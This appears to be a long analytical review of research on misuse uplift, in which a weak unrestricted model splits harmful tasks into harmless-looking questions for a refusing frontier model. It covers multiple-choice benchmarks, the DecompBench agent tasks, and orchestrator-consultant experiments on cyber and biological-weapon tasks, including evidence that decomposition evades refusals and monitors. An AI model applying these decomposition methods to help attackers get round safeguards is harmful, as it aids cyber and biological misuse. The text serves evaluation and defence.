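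The other exception is Mixtral. It scored about the same as Mistral 7B on insecure code when each worked from a single prompt, but when paired with Opus it reached only 31.3%, compared with 49.7% for Mistral 7B. Refusals can't explain the gap, because both models almost never refused. Mixtral may have been worse at editing a program it hadn't written, a skill that the single-prompt test did not measure.

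The evidence that a better frontier model helps is weaker. On insecure code, four of the five weak models did best with Opus, but three did better with Haiku than with Sonnet, and Llama 2 7B did best with Haiku. Llama 2 70B gained more than 35 points when paired with Haiku instead of working alone, but fewer than four more when Opus replaced Haiku. Even Haiku could probably write most of these programs well enough, so a better model had little to add. On the hacking scripts, Mixtral succeeded on 23 tasks with Haiku, 21 with Sonnet and 28 with Opus, and differences of that size could easily be due to chance. Opus also wrote both sets of tasks, which may have given it a small advantage.

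Later work supports the general conclusion better than these tables do. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, studied another way a weak model can benefit from a frontier model's harmless answers, and found that the benefit grew with each newer model from Anthropic and OpenAI. Russinovich and colleagues, using models from 2026, also found that the gain depends heavily on how strong the weak model is.

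Jones and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on what combinations of models can do. An attacker could let the weak model question the frontier model repeatedly, train it to use the frontier model's answers, or start with a Llama model whose refusals had been removed. These are good reasons to think a more determined attacker would have done better in 2024, as long as the measured successes were real.

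### How reliable the measurements are

For insecure code and hacking scripts, a program counted as a success if GPT-4 read it and judged that it worked. The researchers did not run the programs against a target. They used GPT-4 as the judge because the insecure-code experiment alone produced 12,000 outputs, and having security experts check them all would have been too expensive. Some of the researchers struggled to judge the programs without a model's help.

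GPT-4 was a questionable judge of code. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found it the best of eight models, but on one set of Python problems it recognised only 46% of the correct programs and misjudged 35% of the wrong ones. Models of that period also had difficulty finding security flaws. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (2023), renaming a function or variable could change a model's verdict. A review of the field in *Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes large proprietary models such as GPT-4-turbo, the version used here, as the most reliable judges of code, but warns that their verdicts depend on the type of task and the wording of the instructions.

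Random errors of this kind can't explain the largest result. If GPT-4 had wrongly accepted a third of all bad programs, it would have accepted about a third of what Llama 2 70B wrote when splitting alone, but it accepted only 3.3%. A more serious possibility is that GPT-4 favoured programs that looked professional. Jones and colleagues consider such a bias unlikely, partly because the same weak model writes the final answer whether or not it has help. That argument is reasonable for the hacking scripts but less convincing for insecure code, where the weak model edits a program that Claude wrote and the result may still look professional. It seems improbable that bias alone produced the rise from 3.3% to 42.7%, but a small bias could account for Mixtral's six-point rise.

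The researchers labelled all the images themselves instead of relying on GPT-4, working in shuffled order and without being told how each image was made. They could probably still recognise many of DALL-E 3's images by their quality, so the labelling was not fully blind. Even so, the pair's advantage on all three sets makes it less likely that the overall pattern comes from GPT-4's judgement.

The tasks are another limitation. Language models wrote the programming questions, hacking tasks and image captions, and the researchers acknowledge that these vary somewhat less than human-written ones. They argue that the tasks were still varied enough, since a very uniform set would have pushed success rates towards 0% or 100%. This argument addresses variety, but not how closely the tasks resemble what attackers do. Each coding task called for one self-contained program, whereas a real intrusion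 usually involves many steps on a system that the attacker does not fully understand. The margins of error are also probably too narrow, because the cases are not fully independent. Each programming question was used for three flaws, and each pairing of reader and politician for three posts.

The manipulation experiment is the weakest of the four. Its posting histories came from accounts run by a Russian disinformation operation, which the researchers chose because the data was easy to obtain and raised fewer privacy concerns. GPT-4 was therefore predicting the reactions of people who never existed. Its predictions might have been poor even with genuine histories. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports that models playing participants in online debates change their views more often than real people do, but in smaller steps. The models also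 fail to predict which comments people find most convincing, a task close to GPT-4's in this experiment. The manipulation results are evidence that a pair of models can write posts that GPT-4 expects to work, but they don't show whether the posts would change anyone's mind.

### The missing comparison with jailbreaks

The frontier models' near-zero scores depend on how hard the researchers tried to get past their refusals. Jones and colleagues used only mild versions of two known jailbreak techniques, and they suspect that stronger jailbreaks would have worked for some of the tasks. If so, an attacker in 2024 might have done better by persuading Opus to do the whole task than by pairing it with Llama, but the study can't establish which approach was more effective.

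Jones and colleagues replied in 2024 that the relevant measure is what an attacker of a given ability can do. Combining models let their simple automated attacker succeed where it had failed before, and the same may be true for human attackers, however hard jailbreaking becomes. In the final version of the paper, they go further and call the comparison with stronger jailbreaks "largely irrelevant".

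Showing that pairing works without a jailbreak is enough to refute the idea that a model contributes nothing to misuse as long as it refuses harmful requests. But the comparison with jailbreaking still matters to a developer deciding which safeguards to improve first. If a jailbreak gives an attacker the whole answer with little effort, defences against splitting will prevent little harm until the developer has dealt with the jailbreak. Later benchmarks therefore compared the two routes directly.

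## Question benchmarks that measure what the stronger model adds

A high attack success rate shows that a model's refusals failed, but not necessarily that the model added any danger, because the attacker might have completed the same tasks with a weak model that refuses nothing. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, by Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, reports that with minimal prompting, the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B solves more than 90% of the tasks in HarmBench, a well-known collection of harmful requests. Even an attack that got a frontier model to complete every HarmBench task would therefore raise the attacker's success rate by less than ten percentage points.

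As in the crossword example, misuse uplift subtracts the weak model's success rate alone, *A*(*W*), from its success rate with the strong model's help, *A*(*W*, *S*):

*U* = *A*(*W*, *S*) − *A*(*W*).

The formula does not include the strong model's score on direct requests. That score is close to zero for any model that refuses reliably, so almost every attack looks powerful compared with it.

### Success rates above 90%

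*Safe in Isolation, Dangerous Together* (Srivastav and Zhang, 2025) tested splitting on 520 harmful requests. One copy of a model divided each request into questions, another answered them, and a third combined the answers. The test covered five open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and OpenAI's older GPT-3.5-Turbo. When asked directly, the models complied with 4.2% to 26.4% of the requests. With splitting, the rates rose to between 77.5% and 95.4%, and exceeded 90% for four of the six models. Splitting beat four known jailbreaks on five of the models and tied with the best jailbreak on the sixth.

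The researchers used the same model in every role so that nobody could attribute the success to an unguarded model. This isolates the effect of splitting, like the second control in the study by Jones and colleagues. But no unguarded model attempted the same requests, so the study doesn't compare splitting with the attacker's alternative of using one. For the five open-weight models, an attacker could also have removed the refusals and asked directly. The method also isn't pure decomposition, because the copy that combines the answers sees the original request and writes the forbidden text itself. The attack therefore still succeeds only if refusal training fails at that last step.

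The scoring was also lenient. The judge, another language model, counted a response as a success if it addressed the request in any way, even through fiction or with warnings. Only refusals and unrelated responses counted as failures. Vague or mistaken answers could therefore pass, so the success rates mostly measure how often the models did not refuse. Srivastav and Zhang checked a small subset by hand and acknowledge that this isn't enough to validate the judge.

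The choice of judge can change a result considerably. Wahréus, Hussain and Papadimitratos (2025), in *Prompt, Divide, and Conquer*, split 500 requests for malicious code among commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The success rate was 93.8% when a single model judged the programs and 73.2% when a panel of three did. The panel voted on whether each program was complete, specific, on target, logically sound and usable. For attacks on hardware, the rate fell from 98% to 58%. The researchers checked samples themselves and found that the single judge often accepted programs with placeholders instead of working code. They also reviewed five outputs in detail and found logical errors in two.

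Wahréus and colleagues did include one useful control, in which their system developed all the parts together instead of separately. The panel's success rate fell 12 points, from 73.2% to 61.2%. But they did not give the 500 requests to an unguarded weak model, so the 73.2% could reflect a large uplift or none at all.

### Finding questions that are both hard and refused

Brown and colleagues built a benchmark to measure what the stronger model adds. Released in 2025 and revised in 2026, it consists of multiple-choice questions that weak models get wrong, guarded models refuse and unguarded strong models can answer. Existing benchmarks lacked at least one of these properties. HarmBench was too easy, and models hardly ever refused questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to dangerous weapons and cyberattacks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than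 99.9% of the WMDP questions.

The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to make them harder and more dangerous, and then applied three filters to the biology questions.

| Filter | Questions left | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates written by GPT-4.1 | 4,800 | |
| Strong models without refusals all choose the same answer | 4,042 | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet refuses the question | 1,227 | 30% |
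| Weak models answer wrongly in at least four of five runs | 50 | 4% |

The weak models in the last filter were Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Mixtral 8x22B. An appendix describes three rounds of generation with 7,500 candidates in total, so the first figure is uncertain. Either way, only about one candidate in a hundred was kept.

If the weak models had been guessing among the four options, they would have been wrong in at least four of five runs on about 63% of the questions, and those questions would have passed the last filter. Only 4% passed. For most of the refused questions, the weak models either knew the answer or could infer it from the options, so Claude's refusal withheld little. The researchers also searched difficult mathematics problems and standard jailbreak requests, but found none that were both hard enough and refused. Tasks on which a frontier model could provide real uplift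 seem to be much rarer than tasks it refuses.

### Decomposition compared with jailbreaks

In the main experiment, the weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, divided each of the 50 biology questions into smaller ones, put these to a strong model, and used the replies to choose an option. Brown and colleagues tested two forms of this attack. The earlier form was based on work by Jones, Glukhov and their colleagues. The improved form asked more questions and used a version of Qwen trained on harmless examples to divide questions better. They compared both with four jailbreaks and allowed every attack 12 calls to the strong model per question. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

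| Strong model | Best of four jailbreaks | Earlier decomposition | Improved decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18.7 | 45.3 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.7 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
| o3 | 56.7 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.3 | 52.8 | 65.6 |
| GPT-4o | 70.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |
| o1-preview | 76.0 | 60.4 | 64.0 |
| o3-mini | 86.1 | 82.0 | 81.2 |

When asked directly, GPT-5 scored 1.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3.0%, because they refused nearly every question. Claude's score is low partly because the researchers had kept only questions that it refused.

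Decomposition was clearly better than the jailbreaks on GPT-5 and o3 and slightly better on GPT-4o. Jailbreaks did better on o1-preview and o3-mini, and a little better on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet the two were practically tied. Taking the best of four jailbreaks slightly favors them, since one may have done well by chance. Brown and colleagues explain the pattern by the strength of each model's safeguards, which can block a jailbreak prompt but aren't meant to block a harmless-looking question. That explanation fits GPT-5 and o3 well. It fits Claude 3.5 Sonnet less well, because that model also refused almost all the direct questions, yet a jailbreak worked as well as decomposition. The benchmark also tests monitors, and decomposition was harder to detect than jailbreaks.

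The comparison somewhat favors decomposition, though. In a decomposition attack, the weak model gives the final answer, so there is always an answer to score. A jailbreak that ends in a refusal scores zero, although a real attacker could still guess. If every failed jailbreak of GPT-5 was a refusal, guessing at those questions would have raised the 18.7% to about 39% and cut the improved decomposition's lead from 32 points to 12.

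An attacker can also combine decomposition with jailbreaking. On an easier set of 126 biology questions, with Llama 3.1 8B as the strong model, decomposition alone reached 84%. Adding a jailbreak whenever the model refused one of the smaller questions raised this to 87%.

### How much of the score is uplift

GPT-5's 49-point rise, from 1.3% to 50.6%, overstates the uplift. The benchmark's published examples have four options, so an attacker with no model would score about 25% by guessing, which is higher than GPT-5's best jailbreak result of 18.7%.

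The paper describes Qwen2.5-7B as near random guessing when it answers the questions directly. A better baseline is the control in which Qwen did every step, including answering its own smaller questions. It scored between 27.6% and 33.2%, depending on the number of smaller questions. Compared with the higher figure, the improved decomposition adds about 13 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 17 with GPT-5, and between 31 and 48 with the other five strong models. These gains are substantial, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 had the most striking rises over direct questioning, and their gains over this baseline are only about a third as large.

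A simple correction for guessing gives a similar result. If an attacker knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, the expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 50.6% corresponds to knowing about 34% of the answers, and Qwen's 33.2% to about 11%. The correction is rough because plausible wrong options can push a weak model's score below chance.

The same control supports the claim that the strong model supplies the missing knowledge. Training Qwen to divide questions better helped only when a stronger model answered them. When Qwen also had to answer them, scores stayed around 30%.

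Oddly, GPT-5 gave less help than the older o3 and GPT-4o, and the benchmark does not establish why. One possible reason is that GPT-5 was trained to give partial answers, which might make its replies to the smaller questions less useful. If so, the training reduced the uplift without removing it.

### When the weak model is not very weak

Brown and colleagues repeated the test with four much larger open-weight models in place of Qwen2.5-7B. The table again gives the percentage of correct answers. The score for Kimi K2 working alone is calculated from its reported uplift.

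| Open-weight model | Alone | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68 | 78 | 88 |
| Qwen3-235B | 73 | 73 | 85 |
| Kimi K2 | 50 | 76 | 83 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34 | 71 | 81 |

Llama gained the most, 37 points with GPT-5 and 47 with Gemini 2.5. But Llama and Kimi scored low alone partly because they refused some questions, and an attacker could remove those refusals. The two Qwen models better show how much knowledge a stronger model adds. GPT-5 added ten points to one of them and nothing to the other, while Gemini 2.5 added 20 and 12. The researchers spent less time adjusting the attack for these models, so a more careful attacker might gain more.

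Both of these Qwen models scored higher alone than the small Qwen did with GPT-5's help. An attacker who can run Qwen3-235B would do better to ask it directly than to pair Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-5. The researchers chose the 50 questions because they were hard for the models used as a filter, so the set loses its value as a measure of uplift when better open models appear. Measuring the uplift from today's frontier models requires running the filter again with today's open models, and even fewer questions may pass.

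Brown and colleagues argue that such tests would remain useful even if open models caught up completely. An attacker might still benefit from a provider's faster hardware, or from tools and private data that the provider connects to its model. They also suggest that a weak model can stand in for a person with limited expertise, which would make the benchmark a cheap substitute for studies with human participants. They acknowledge that the substitution is imperfect. A person can consult other sources and notice when an answer makes no sense, but may fail at practical work that no multiple-choice question covers.

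### Why splitting a question usually makes the answer worse

Brown and colleagues tested whether decomposition succeeds because answering many smaller questions takes more computation than answering one, since language models often answer better when they spend more computation on a problem. They used GPT-4.1 as the strong model and Mixtral 8x22B as the weak one. Accuracy rose with the number of smaller questions on their own benchmark, whose questions GPT-4.1 refused when asked them whole, but on WMDP questions, which GPT-4.1 answers without refusing, splitting gave lower accuracy than asking directly.

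Splitting a task adds chances for error, so it is worthwhile only when the frontier model would refuse the whole task. In the quiz about Mendelssohn, the frontier model could have named the composer at once, whereas the small model could ask the wrong questions or draw the wrong conclusion.

A test on questions that models don't refuse can show that information passes through the smaller questions, but it can't show what an attacker gains by splitting. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* measured information leakage on WMDP, where the strong models would have answered the original questions. Brown and colleagues consider WMDP a poor stand-in for misuse for this reason. They make a related objection to the study by Jones and colleagues, because later models such as GPT-4o did not refuse its published example tasks.

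### Fifty questions without verified answers

With 50 questions, each one is worth two points. The 13-point uplift with Claude 3.5 Sonnet equals about six questions, and the 17-point uplift with GPT-5 about nine. If the questions count as a sample of all those that could have passed the filters, a score near 50% has a standard error of up to seven points. The researchers repeated each attack up to five times, which averages out some of the luck in individual runs but doesn't add any questions. Sampling error is too small to explain the uplifts above 30 points, but the two smaller uplifts are less certain.

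The cybersecurity set has only 15 questions, so each one is worth almost seven percentage points. Brown and colleagues found modest uplift on this set, which they attribute partly to the models refusing fewer of its questions in the first place.

Nobody verified the answers independently. An answer counts as correct if several strong models agreed on it, but strong models can make the same mistake, and the difficulty filter tends to concentrate such mistakes. Suppose the models had agreed on a wrong answer for just 2% of the 1,227 questions that reached the last filter, or about 25. A weak model that answered those questions correctly would have been marked wrong, so many of them could have ended up among the final 50. The attack would then score well on them by repeating the strong models' mistakes.

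Some evidence suggests that the problem is not on that scale. The researchers compared ten models that seldom refuse and found a rank correlation of 0.94 between their scores on the benchmark and their general ability in biology. The correlation was only 0.11 for the biology part of WMDP. Random errors in half the answers would probably have weakened the relationship, but errors that capable models share might not have, because the more capable models would still score higher. Fifty questions are few enough for biologists to check by hand, which would give better evidence than any correlation.

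### DecompBench: the same idea for agents

Multiple-choice tests measure knowledge, but much misuse involves acting on a computer system. DecompBench, by Kothamasu and colleagues, applies similar requirements to agents. Each task must be harmful as a whole and need several dependent steps that look harmless in isolation, and a weak model without refusals must be unable to complete it. Williams (2026) explains in *A Browser Extension for Users, a Stress Test for Developers*, a Carnegie Mellon University article, that the benchmark is meant to help developers identify how attackers could divide harmful tasks.

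To build such tasks, the DecompBench researchers catalogued 335 simple actions available in a simulated workplace, such as reading a database or posting a message. They wrote 101 templates for harmful tasks by hand, each showing which steps depend on the results of others. An automatic procedure filled the templates with suitable actions, and GPT-4o described the resulting tasks in ordinary language. The researchers then checked all 253 tasks. The tasks fall into eight categories, but tampering with audit records and financial crime make up almost half.

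GPT-4o then divided each task into three to nine subtasks, six on average. When the researchers cleared an agent's conversation history between subtasks, they left the files and database entries from earlier steps in place. A task counted as complete only if it passed every check, a much stricter standard than counting every response that isn't a refusal. About three quarters of the checks followed fixed rules, such as testing whether a particular database entry existed. GPT-4o judged the others wholly or in part, and agreed with a human on 91% of a sample of 150.

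The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent refused and the percentage it completed. In the split condition, refusing any one subtask counts as a refusal.

| Agent | Refused whole | Refused split | Completed whole | Completed split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 68.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5 | 92.9 | 9.1 | 0.0 | 64.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 53.0 |
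| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7 | 16.6 | 0.0 | 48.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 14.6 | 0.0 | 42.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8 | 1.8 | 15.7 | 32.0 |

The more capable models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed fewer split tasks than the same companies' smaller models. GPT-5.6 Sol was 20 points behind GPT-5-mini, and Claude Opus 5 was 25 points behind Claude Haiku 4.5. The larger models refused more often, but this explains at most 11 points of the first gap and eight of the second. Kothamasu and colleagues read records of the runs and attributed the failures to overthinking. They ran the larger models once and the smaller ones three times, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Still, the results suggest that a more capable model doesn't always help an attacker more.

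The effect of splitting depends heavily on how the tasks were chosen. The researchers ran GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-Coder-30B on MT-AgentRisk, an earlier benchmark that divides tasks taken from other collections. The three agents refused only 20% to 55% of the whole tasks, and splitting raised their completion rates from about 30% to between 45% and 51%. DecompBench produces larger changes for two of the three agents because they refuse more of its whole tasks and fewer of its parts than they do on MT-AgentRisk. It is therefore a poor basis for estimating how often splitting would help with an arbitrary harmful task.

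DecompBench also lacks a number needed to calculate uplift, the weak Llama model's score on the split tasks. Llama failed every whole task, but the researchers never gave it the split versions, which are easier and which an attacker with only a weak model could also use. The nearest substitute is Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small open-weight agent that seldom refused. The other six agents scored 11 to 36 points above its 32.0%, a much smaller gain than the 43 to 68 points suggested by Llama's zero. Because each agent worked alone, these differences only estimate what an attacker gains by replacing one agent with another, rather than by combining them.

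## Experiments with agents that consult a stronger model

DecompBench shows how far one agent gets when someone gives it a harmful task in pieces. It leaves open whether a weak agent that knows the whole goal would get further by asking a frontier model for help. Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft tested this in September 2026. They call it capability laundering, because the weak agent asks the frontier model harmless questions and uses the answers for a harmful task that the frontier model would refuse to help with.

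### Orchestrator and consultant

The orchestrator runs on the attacker's own computer, inside a harness (software that lets it run commands, keep notes and submit work). When the orchestrator needs help, it can send a question to the consultant, which has no access to the orchestrator's files or earlier questions.

Jones and colleagues fixed the order of the steps in their experiments, and the weak model could not send follow-up questions. Here the orchestrator chooses what to send and when, tries out each answer, and can send another question if the first answer doesn't work. In the quiz about Mendelssohn, the small model would itself detect that it needs the location of the Elbphilharmonie. After receiving the answer, Hamburg, it would find both Brahms and Mendelssohn on its list and request Darwin's year of birth to choose between them.

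The researchers tested four orchestrators, all modified to remove their refusals: Google's Gemma-4-31B and Gemma-4-12B, Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. The consultants for the cybersecurity tasks were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The team informed the affected companies before publishing and shares the attack software only with researchers whose purpose it has checked.

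### How a task qualifies for the test

When a pair of models solves a task, the consultant may have contributed nothing. The orchestrator might have managed alone, perhaps because the harness helped it, or the frontier model might have done the whole task on request. Russinovich and colleagues therefore compared four conditions:

- the frontier model as offered, with the provider's own safeguards and nothing added;
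- the frontier model under an added refusal policy, a written instruction to decline offensive hacking;
- the orchestrator with the harness only;
- the orchestrator with the harness and the consultant.

The first three conditions select the tasks, and the fourth measures the result. The table shows how the selection works for four invented tasks.

| Task | Frontier model as offered | Frontier model with added policy | Orchestrator with harness only | Does it qualify? |
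|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Solves | Refuses | Fails | Yes |
| B | Fails | Refuses | Fails | No, the consultant may lack the skill |
| C | Solves | Solves | Fails | No, the attacker could request the whole task |
| D | Solves | Refuses | Solves | No, the orchestrator needs no help |

Each model had up to three attempts at a task and passed if any attempt succeeded. The researchers fixed the list of qualifying tasks, called uplift candidates, before they gave any orchestrator access to a consultant. The orchestrator had failed every candidate alone, so uplift is the share of candidates it solves with help. This baseline is stricter than testing the bare model because the orchestrator already has every benefit of the harness.

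### Results on the cybersecurity tasks

The tasks came from two benchmarks, each with 43 usable tasks. In CyBench, a collection of exercises from security competitions, the agent has to find a hidden string in a deliberately vulnerable system. In BountyBench, which uses known flaws in real open-source projects, the agent must produce an attack that works on the vulnerable version but fails after the official fix. A program checks the results for both benchmarks, whereas the 2024 scores relied on a language model to grade the code.

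The table gives the number of candidates that each orchestrator solved with each consultant.

| Orchestrator | CyBench, GPT-5.5 | CyBench, Opus 4.8 | BountyBench, GPT-5.5 | BountyBench, Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 8 of 14 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 of 16 | 4 of 11 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 4 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 6 of 21 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 22 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2 of 21 | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 8 |

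These fractions apply only to tasks that the orchestrator had failed, so they look larger than the effect on the whole benchmark. GPT-5.5 as offered solved 32 CyBench tasks. Gemma-4-31B solved 18 of those 32 with the harness alone, which left 14 candidates. It recovered eight of them with a consultant, raising its total to 26 and its share of the tasks GPT-5.5 solved from 56% to 81%. On BountyBench, Gemma-4-31B solved 14 tasks alone and 17 with GPT-5.5's help, compared with 23 for GPT-5.5. Both assisted totals assume that Gemma would still have solved its earlier tasks if it had had a consultant. The researchers did not check this, because they ran the assisted condition only on the candidates.

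The choice of consultant made less difference than the percentages suggest. Gemma-4-31B solved 57% of its CyBench candidates with GPT-5.5 and 78% with Opus, but the two sets of candidates only partly overlap. Of the eight tasks in both sets, it solved five with either consultant and two more only with Opus. Muse-Glimmer solved the same six CyBench tasks with either consultant.

### The weak model as the bottleneck

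The choice of orchestrator mattered much more, as the task-by-task results for the two Gemma models show. All 14 of the larger model's CyBench candidates with GPT-5.5 were also candidates for the smaller one. The larger model solved eight of them with GPT-5.5's help, while the smaller model solved none with the same help available. The smaller model's only two successes with GPT-5.5 were on tasks that the larger model could do without a consultant. With Opus, the larger model solved seven of its nine candidates, and the smaller one solved none of those nine.

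Size does not explain all of this. Muse-Glimmer has almost as many parameters as the larger Gemma, yet it recovered nothing on BountyBench, where even the 12-billion-parameter Gemma recovered two tasks with GPT-5.5 and one with Opus. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes the model as designed especially for agents that run locally, so it seemed suited to this role. Removing its refusals may have damaged other abilities, but the researchers used modified versions of all four orchestrators, so their results can't show whether it did.

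Russinovich and colleagues also point out that an orchestrator's score without help doesn't reliably predict how much it gains from help. Qwen3.6-27B and the larger Gemma each solved 14 BountyBench tasks alone, but with GPT-5.5's help, Qwen recovered none of its nine candidates and Gemma recovered three. A difference of three tasks could be luck. On CyBench, where the numbers are similarly small, Muse-Glimmer and the smaller Gemma each solved 11 of GPT-5.5's 32 tasks alone, and GPT-5.5's help added six for Muse-Glimmer and two for Gemma.

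The researchers examined one BountyBench task closely to see what separates a good orchestrator from a bad one. The larger Gemma solved it with either consultant, asking three questions each time. It first inspected the local files to find out what a successful submission required, then asked about one obstacle at a time and tested each answer before moving on. Muse-Glimmer failed all six attempts, although it asked 18, 21 and 27 questions in the three with Opus. It kept asking the consultant to read files that only Muse-Glimmer could open, and asking about facts it had already received.

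More questions or a better consultant might not have helped Muse-Glimmer. The orchestrator has to work out what is missing, remember what it has established and fit the answers together, and no consultant can do this without seeing the task. Small models tend to be weak at this. *AgentFloor* (2026) compared GPT-5 with 16 open-weight models on 30 tool-using tasks. The best open-weight model, a 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, matched GPT-5 overall, but the remaining gap was concentrated in tasks that require planning over many steps.

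How much an attacker gains from a frontier model depends heavily on which open-weight models are available. A developer that tests its new model with one weak orchestrator may conclude that the model adds almost nothing, and a better orchestrator released a month later could make that conclusion wrong. Better orchestrators can make more use of a consultant, but they also solve more tasks alone, which leaves fewer for the consultant to add. The first effect was stronger among the four orchestrators tested on CyBench with GPT-5.5. The larger Gemma solved the most tasks alone and also gained the most from consultation.

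Defenders can also intervene at this bottleneck. Russinovich and colleagues suggest making it harder to remove refusals from open-weight models, and testing whether the modified models can still plan and combine answers over a long task. They acknowledge that a person could still divide the task by hand, but that person would lose the automation that makes repeated attempts easy.

### What the added refusal policy changes

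The researchers kept only the cybersecurity tasks that the frontier model solved on direct request. OpenAI described the safeguards released with GPT-5.5 as its strongest so far, but the model still completed 32 of the 43 competition exercises when asked directly. This is unsurprising, since students and professionals do such exercises to learn. The refusals in the experiment came from the researchers' own policy, which is stricter than the providers'. An attacker could therefore have sent one of these tasks whole to GPT-5.5 or Opus, without an orchestrator.

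The results are therefore best understood as a test of a hypothetical remedy, in which OpenAI made GPT-5.5 refuse all such tasks. An attacker with the larger Gemma would still have completed 26 of the 32 CyBench tasks, 18 of them without any frontier model, so the refusals would have prevented six. On BountyBench, they would have prevented six of 23. With the smaller Gemma, they would have prevented 19 of the 32 CyBench tasks. Stricter refusals would thus have seriously hindered an attacker with the smaller Gemma but only slightly hindered one with the larger, although both models are small enough to run locally.

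The policy also instructed the model to consider the help it had given over the whole conversation, but that can do little when each question arrives in a separate conversation.

The selection excluded any task that the frontier model as offered failed because its provider's safeguards blocked it, yet those are the tasks for which an attacker has a reason to use a consultant. There are signs that the "as offered" scores understate what the models can do. Opus 4.8 solved 25 of the 43 CyBench tasks. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 35 CyBench tasks that Anthropic gave it, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on another model. Differences in the tasks and the test software could explain some of this gap. Safeguards may also explain some of it, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 outperforms its predecessor on most cyber tests without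 safeguards but only matches it with them.

Brown and colleagues kept only questions that a commercial model refused without any added instruction. Their benchmark is closer to an attacker's real situation, but they had to infer the correct answers from agreement among models. The Microsoft team used an added policy to get refusals on tasks whose solutions a program can check. Nobody has yet published a cybersecurity test that combines checkable tasks with refusals by the provider's own safeguards.

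### Small sets and second chances

Few candidates remain after three rounds of filtering, so the success rates are uncertain. Eight successes in 14 are compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about a third to four fifths. The larger Gemma with Opus succeeded on two of three BountyBench candidates, which is compatible with a rate from about a fifth to more than nine tenths, so reporting it as 67% is almost meaningless. For this reason, Russinovich and colleagues print the counts beside their percentages and treat the results mainly as descriptive. The difference between the two Gemma models on CyBench is large enough to be informative despite the small counts, but most of the other differences between orchestrators are not.

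Choosing tasks because a model failed them also creates a bias. Suppose an orchestrator solves an exercise in one attempt out of five. It will fail three times in a row about half the time, and the exercise then becomes a candidate. Given three more attempts, it would solve the exercise about half the time without help, and that success would count as uplift. Repeating the harness-only runs on the candidates would show how often this happens, but the protocol included those runs only before selection.

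The effect of the extra attempts is probably modest. The researchers ran the orchestrators with little randomness, which makes repeated attempts more alike. On BountyBench, Qwen made a second set of attempts at nine tasks with help from GPT-5.5 and still solved none. But the larger Gemma came closest to GPT-5.5 on CyBench, so it may have had more near misses than the others, and one or two of its eight recoveries could be due to the extra attempts alone.

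Other features of the study probably make the danger look smaller than it is. The orchestrators had limited context windows, and each attempt ended after 15 rounds of action on CyBench or 20 on BountyBench. An attacker could raise both limits, though that would also help an orchestrator without a consultant. Opus 4.8 was also not the strongest possible consultant, since Anthropic rated its cyber abilities well below those of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with restricted access.

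### Biology scores and the effect of the harness

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 blocked direct requests about biological weapons so consistently that the researchers could not measure what the models could do. That ruled out selecting candidates as before, so they scored written answers instead. A specialist in biological weapons risks wrote requests covering eight steps of a hypothetical attack, with a 100-point marking scheme for each step. The larger Gemma answered every request alone, then with the harness, and then with a consultant, giving 200 answers in each condition. The consultants were GPT-5.5 and, in place of Opus, xAI's Grok-4.3, which has no strict filter on biological questions.

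Across all the steps, Gemma averaged 62.3 points alone, 75.3 with the harness and 83.1 with either consultant. When the researchers sent the requests directly to the frontier models as their providers offer them, GPT-5.5 scored about zero and Grok-4.3 scored 26.0, because they refused or blocked so many. Unlike in the cybersecurity tests, the refusals that consultation got around here were largely the providers' own.

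In their abstract, Russinovich and colleagues attribute the whole rise from 62.3 to 83.1 to consultation, but their control shows that the harness produced 13.0 of those 20.8 points and the consultant 7.8. The harness gave Gemma information from the marking scheme and instructions for dividing the request, but no knowledge from a frontier model. Some of the 13.0 points may therefore come from knowing the judge's criteria, an advantage a real attacker would lack without a specialist's marking scheme.

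The consultant's 7.8-point gain is too consistent to be chance, even if the five repeats of each request count as a single observation. It is less certain what the gain measures, because Grok-4.3 judged all the answers, including those it had helped to produce. It gave answers prepared with GPT-5.5 the same average score, so there is no sign that it favoured its own contributions. It could still have favoured the style or added detail that help from any frontier model brings, whether or not the detail was correct. The specialist's review of the answers reduces this risk, but the researchers acknowledge that the judge may be biased and that higher scores may not translate into real ability.

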